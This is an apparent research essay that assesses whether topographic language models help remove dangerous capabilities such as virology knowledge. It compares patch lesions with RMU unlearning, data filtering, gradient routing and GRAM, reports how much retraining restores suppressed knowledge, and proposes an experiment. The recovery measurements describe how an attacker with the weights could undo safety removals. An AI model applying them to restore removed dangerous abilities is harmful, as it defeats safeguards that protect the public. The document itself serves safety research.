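A developer might not have to train a topographic model from scratch. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that their projections could in principle fit a sheet to any multimodal foundation model. They also write that a compact patch lets an experimenter target one category without affecting units that belong to others. Removing a capability would depend on that separation, but their experiment with face units doesn't test it, because they chose the units by selectivity, not by position.

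### Similar neighbours and shared units

Even when neighbouring units respond alike, a patch of them stays connected to the rest of the model and can serve several functions. If 20 abilities each rely on a fifth of a sheet's units, the average unit serves four of them, wherever the units are placed. Changing that average would require changing what the units compute, and there is little evidence that spatial losses do this. In Topoformer, activity for quite different kinds of sentence overlapped almost completely.

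The edges of a patch would also be hard to cut cleanly, because TopoLM's loss favours gradual maps. In a 6 by 6 patch, 20 of the 36 units lie on the edge. A tight cut would leave some of the capability behind, and widening it to remove the rest would damage whatever lies next to the patch.

Golechha and colleagues trained networks with a loss that directly penalises interactions between clusters of units. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks developed smaller circuits, but the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks. Isolation evidently doesn't produce specialisation by itself.

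A developer also cannot choose which capabilities get their own patch, and would find out which ones did only after training. The spatial loss uses no labels, so it can be just as low when virology shares its units with medicine, statistics and the formal style of scientific papers as when virology has its own region. Sharing may well be better for predicting text, because virology papers contain all of those things.

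### Five tokens in a batch

Dangerous subjects are also rare in training text, so they barely affect TopoLM's spatial loss. If two otherwise independent units both rise by $k$ standard deviations on a share $p$ of the tokens, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{p(1-p)k^2}{1+p(1-p)k^2}$$

If one token in 10,000 concerns virology, a TopoLM batch of 49,152 tokens contains about five of them. Even if both units respond very strongly, with $k$ = 5, their correlation is only 0.0025. Chance alone shifts a correlation over that many tokens by about 0.0045, so the effect of virology is too small to detect in a single batch. Virology would have to raise both units' activity by 40 standard deviations to make them correlate as strongly as two units that rise by 1 standard deviation on verbs, which make up a fifth of tokens.

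In practice, text about a rare subject comes in whole passages. If one passage in 10,000 is about virology, about one batch in 208 contains such a passage, and in that batch the same two units correlate at 0.34. The other 207 batches do nothing to bring the units together, so the effect averaged over training is no stronger than before.

A developer could address this by calculating the spatial loss on text that contains far more virology than usual. But someone would have to label the virology to choose that text, and a developer with labels has more direct methods. The weight smoothing in TopoNets may also help, since it doesn't depend on how often a subject appears.

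### One capability on 24 sheets

The exhaustive search described above works only if a capability depends on one patch. TopoLM has 24 separate sheets, and a capability could occupy a patch on each. With 529 possible positions per sheet, there are about 10⁶⁵ ways to place the 24 patches, more than the number of ways to pick 36 scattered units from one sheet.

The engineer would have to build up the set one patch at a time, each time adding the patch whose deletion most reduces the model's virology ability. This can fail when two layers write the same information to the residual stream, because deleting the patch in either layer alone has little effect and the search misses both.

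Also, after a patch is deleted from one layer, the other 23 layers still write to the same residual coordinates. Shuffling the positions scatters those coordinates across the other layers' sheets.

The unshuffled version of TopoLM, which Rathi and colleagues rejected, would be better suited to removing a capability by cutting out a patch. Every layer in that version uses the same positions, so a patch in the same place on all 24 sheets covers the same 36 coordinates. Deleting it everywhere prevents any layer from writing to those coordinates, leaving only what the token's initial vector put there. The engineer would also be back to 529 candidate patches. Other coordinates might still carry the same information, but this variant would be easy to test.

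### Silenced or forgotten

Even if a search finds a patch whose removal stops the model from answering questions about virology, the knowledge may still be in the weights. Deleting a 6 by 6 patch from each of TopoLM's 24 sheets removes the weights that feed those output units. If the MLPs have the usual fourfold width, that is about 1.7 million weights, or 1.3 per cent of the model. The hidden units that responded to virology terms remain, as do all the later layers that used the result. Someone who obtains the model can retrain all its weights, including the deleted ones, and may only need to reconnect parts that still work. In a mixture-of-experts model, retraining on everyday dialogue restored part of the ability lost when experts were damaged, even though those experts stayed frozen.

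Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model often have this weakness. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured it in a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They suppressed biology with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject. They then retrained the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the original did.

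| Method | Retraining steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Never trained on biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Never trained on biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. The models trained on filtered text had to be trained on more than 60 per cent as much biology as the original, as would be expected if they were learning the subject almost from the beginning, while RMU's model needed less than 10 per cent as much as the original.

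Nobody has reported where a patch lesion would fall between these extremes. A lesion deletes weights, which RMU doesn't, but the remaining 98.7 per cent of TopoLM's weights would still have been trained on virology text, unlike those of a filtered model.

### Reserving units for a capability

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Before training, the developer reserves some units for a subject, then trains the model so that text on that subject changes mainly those units. Deleting them afterwards should remove most of what the model learned from that text.

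Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. In each block of the Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units of the MLP for biology. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Units active | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
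| Unlabelled | All | All |

Switching off the reserved units for part of the ordinary text prepares the model to work without them. Shilov and colleagues did this for only a tenth of the non-biology text and treated the rest as unlabelled.

The original method blocked the learning signal as it passed backwards through chosen activations. This also distorted the updates of other weights and let some knowledge of the subject end up in weights outside the reserved set. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the updates normally and discard the ones they don't want. In a test with English and Spanish stories, this version preserved the model's English better and removed its Spanish more completely.

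After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved units, the Wikipedia model needed 350 retraining steps to recover its biology knowledge, as many as the strictly filtered model. The method also slowed the learning of everything else. The paper reports that reaching the same general performance took 5 per cent more computation in one place and 6 per cent in another. The retraining result slightly overstates the model's resistance, because the model had also become a little worse in general. When they compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, its recovery ended up similar to that of the model whose training data excluded only biology articles.

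Labels at this scale always contain mistakes, but gradient routing tolerates them well. Shilov and colleagues left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled when training a 64-million-parameter model. After the reserved units were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text activates and updates them more strongly than the model's other units. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny.

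### Separate modules, up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues extended the idea in GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small MLP to every block for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject runs through both the main model and the matching module, but while it always updates the module, it updates the main model only with a set probability. Switching off a module after training removes its subject, and switching on several gives a user several subjects at once.

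That probability controls a trade-off between keeping performance on the main text and removing the topics. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, performance on the main text rose from 0.90 to 0.97, but performance on the removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. They set the probability to 0.3 for the results below.

These scores are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.77 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 77 per cent of the way through its training. The last column gives the ratio after 75 steps of retraining on the removed topics.

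| Method | Main text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models on filtered text | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, applied after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

After GRAM removed a topic, the model scored 0.77 on it, close to the 0.78 of models trained on data with the topic filtered out, so GRAM removed about as much as filtering did. Both scores are high because a model trained without stories about aliens still learns English and the usual patterns of children's stories. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on the unwanted topics, lost nearly all its effect after retraining.

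Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each made up 0.25 per cent of the tokens. GRAM stayed close to data filtering at every size, and for both methods the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. This is the most relevant result for removing a real capability, because each subject was a fairly small share of the text, though still 25 times as common as one token in 10,000.

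The larger experiments also have limits. Roland and colleagues ran the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them to do harm. Their retraining attack always used about half a million tokens per subject, which is 1.3 per cent of the subject's training text for the 800-million model but about 0.2 per cent for the largest, so larger models would seem more resistant even if nothing else changed. They also don't know whether later training, such as training to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

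A simpler method did almost as well in many of these tests. A developer can train the main model without the sensitive subjects, freeze it, and then train a small adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Its score on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the adapters and data filtering, which had treated the unlabelled virology as ordinary text. GRAM also performed better when several subjects were switched on together.

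*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient routing to the later training of much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Gradient routing doesn't need a sheet, because what the reserved units learn depends on which text updates them, whatever their position. It avoids most of the obstacles to cutting out a patch: the developer chooses the capability, the labels make up for its rarity, and the reserved units exist in every block. But Roland and colleagues warn of a problem for both approaches, which is that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it. A user could also supply the removed knowledge in the prompt, a weakness that Shilov and colleagues expect their models to share with models trained on filtered data.

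Topography may still have one advantage over gradient routing, which can remove only subjects that someone labelled before training. Topography requires no such decision in advance, so if a company discovers a worrying ability in a finished model, a map might still show which units to remove. Developers could also combine the methods by reserving a region of a sheet and letting the spatial loss draw related units towards it, but none of these papers tries this.

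### Pairs of units in a large model

Topo-Omni, with 3 billion parameters, is far larger than the other topographic language models but much smaller than the models that developers worry about. Open-weight models had reached about 1 trillion parameters by July 2025, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 coordinates, compared with TopoLM's 784.

A layer with $N$ units has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so widening a sheet from 784 to 7,168 units raises the number of pairs about 84-fold, from 306,936 to 25.7 million. The model's weight matrices grow just as fast. A block like those in GPT-2 has about $12N^2$ weights, and comparing all pairs on its two sheets takes about $2N^2$ multiplications per token. The spatial loss would therefore add at most about 17 per cent to the arithmetic at any width.

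A sheet that joins all the layers is more demanding because units in different layers also form pairs. Topo-Omni's sheet has roughly 156,000 units, which form about 12 billion pairs. Storing one correlation per pair would take about 48 gigabytes. AlKhamissi and colleagues considered the full loss too computationally intensive, so they sampled neighbourhoods instead.

Sampling keeps the computation manageable but limits how far the loss reaches. In TopoLM, the loss compares units up to 10 rows or columns apart, more than a third of the sheet's width. On a square sheet of about 7,000 units, 10 steps is only an eighth of the width. The loss would then not discourage a capability from forming in several distant patches, and each additional patch makes the search harder. Tripling the reach would restore the original proportion, but each neighbourhood would contain about 64 times as many pairs.

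Adding a sheet to a pretrained model avoids having to train a large one from scratch. However, the projections alone could produce a clear map, as they may have done in Topo-Omni, while the model's computations remain as entangled as before.

### An experiment that could decide it

A test of whether topography helps with removal would lesion patches in a topographic language model, make comparable lesions in its non-topographic baseline, and then try to retrain both. TopoLM is large enough for a first test. It could target a subject such as biology, which is common enough to measure well, and a rarer one such as virology, to see whether frequency matters.

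In each model, the experimenters would compare three lesions of equal size:

| Lesion | How to choose the units | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best patch | The contiguous patch whose deletion harms the target most relative to other text | The removal a developer would attempt |
| Scattered units | The units most selective for the target, wherever they are | Whether insisting on a patch makes removal worse |
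| Random patch | A patch of the same shape at a random position | Whether deleting any group of similar neighbours does the same damage |

The random patch matters because neighbouring units in a topographic model partly duplicate one another. Deleting a patch removes all the copies together, which could do more harm than deleting the same number of units chosen at random, even if the patch has no special function.

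Lesions of 1, 5 and 10 per cent would remove about 8, 39 and 78 units from a single sheet, or 188, 940 and 1,880 units from all 24. The experimenters should replace each unit's activation with its average on ordinary text, so that unusual values don't cause extra damage. They should also choose patches on one set of texts and score them on another, because the best of 12,696 patches will look good partly by luck.

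The baseline's units have random positions, so any patch on its sheets is a random set of units. For a fair comparison, the experimenters could swap the units' positions after training until similar units lie together, much as Margalit and colleagues arranged the TDANN's units before training. This changes only the map, not the model. If patches on the rearranged baseline worked as well as patches on TopoLM, the spatial loss would have been unnecessary.

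For each lesion, the experimenters would record how much the loss rises on the target subject, on neighbouring subjects such as medicine, and on general text. Comparisons between lesions must account for both the effect on the target and the damage elsewhere. A patch whose removal raises the loss by 0.3 on virology and 0.05 on general text is worse than scattered units whose removal raises it by 0.3 on virology and 0.02 on general text.

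They would then retrain every lesioned model on the target subject, leaving all weights free to change, including the deleted ones, as a real attacker would. A model trained without the target text and another trained with gradient routing would serve as examples of good removal. The spatial loss would be useful for removal if cutting the best patch from TopoLM worked better than cutting scattered units from the baseline, and if the target then took nearly as long to relearn as in the model trained without the target text. The second condition looks harder to meet because a patch lesion leaves so much of the network in place.

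The models should count as the independent observations, not the subjects or the patches. Whether Ranka and colleagues' patching result was significant depended on this choice. At least five training runs of each kind of model would be safer than their three. Training TopoLM took four processors five days, so five runs each of the topographic, baseline, filtered and gradient-routed models would take about 400 processor-days.

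Some of this work could start without training, because AlKhamissi and colleagues have released Topo-Omni's weights and the original Qwen model is also public. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could delete contiguous patches of units from Topo-Omni's language module, delete the same number of selective units from Qwen's, and compare which abilities each model loses.
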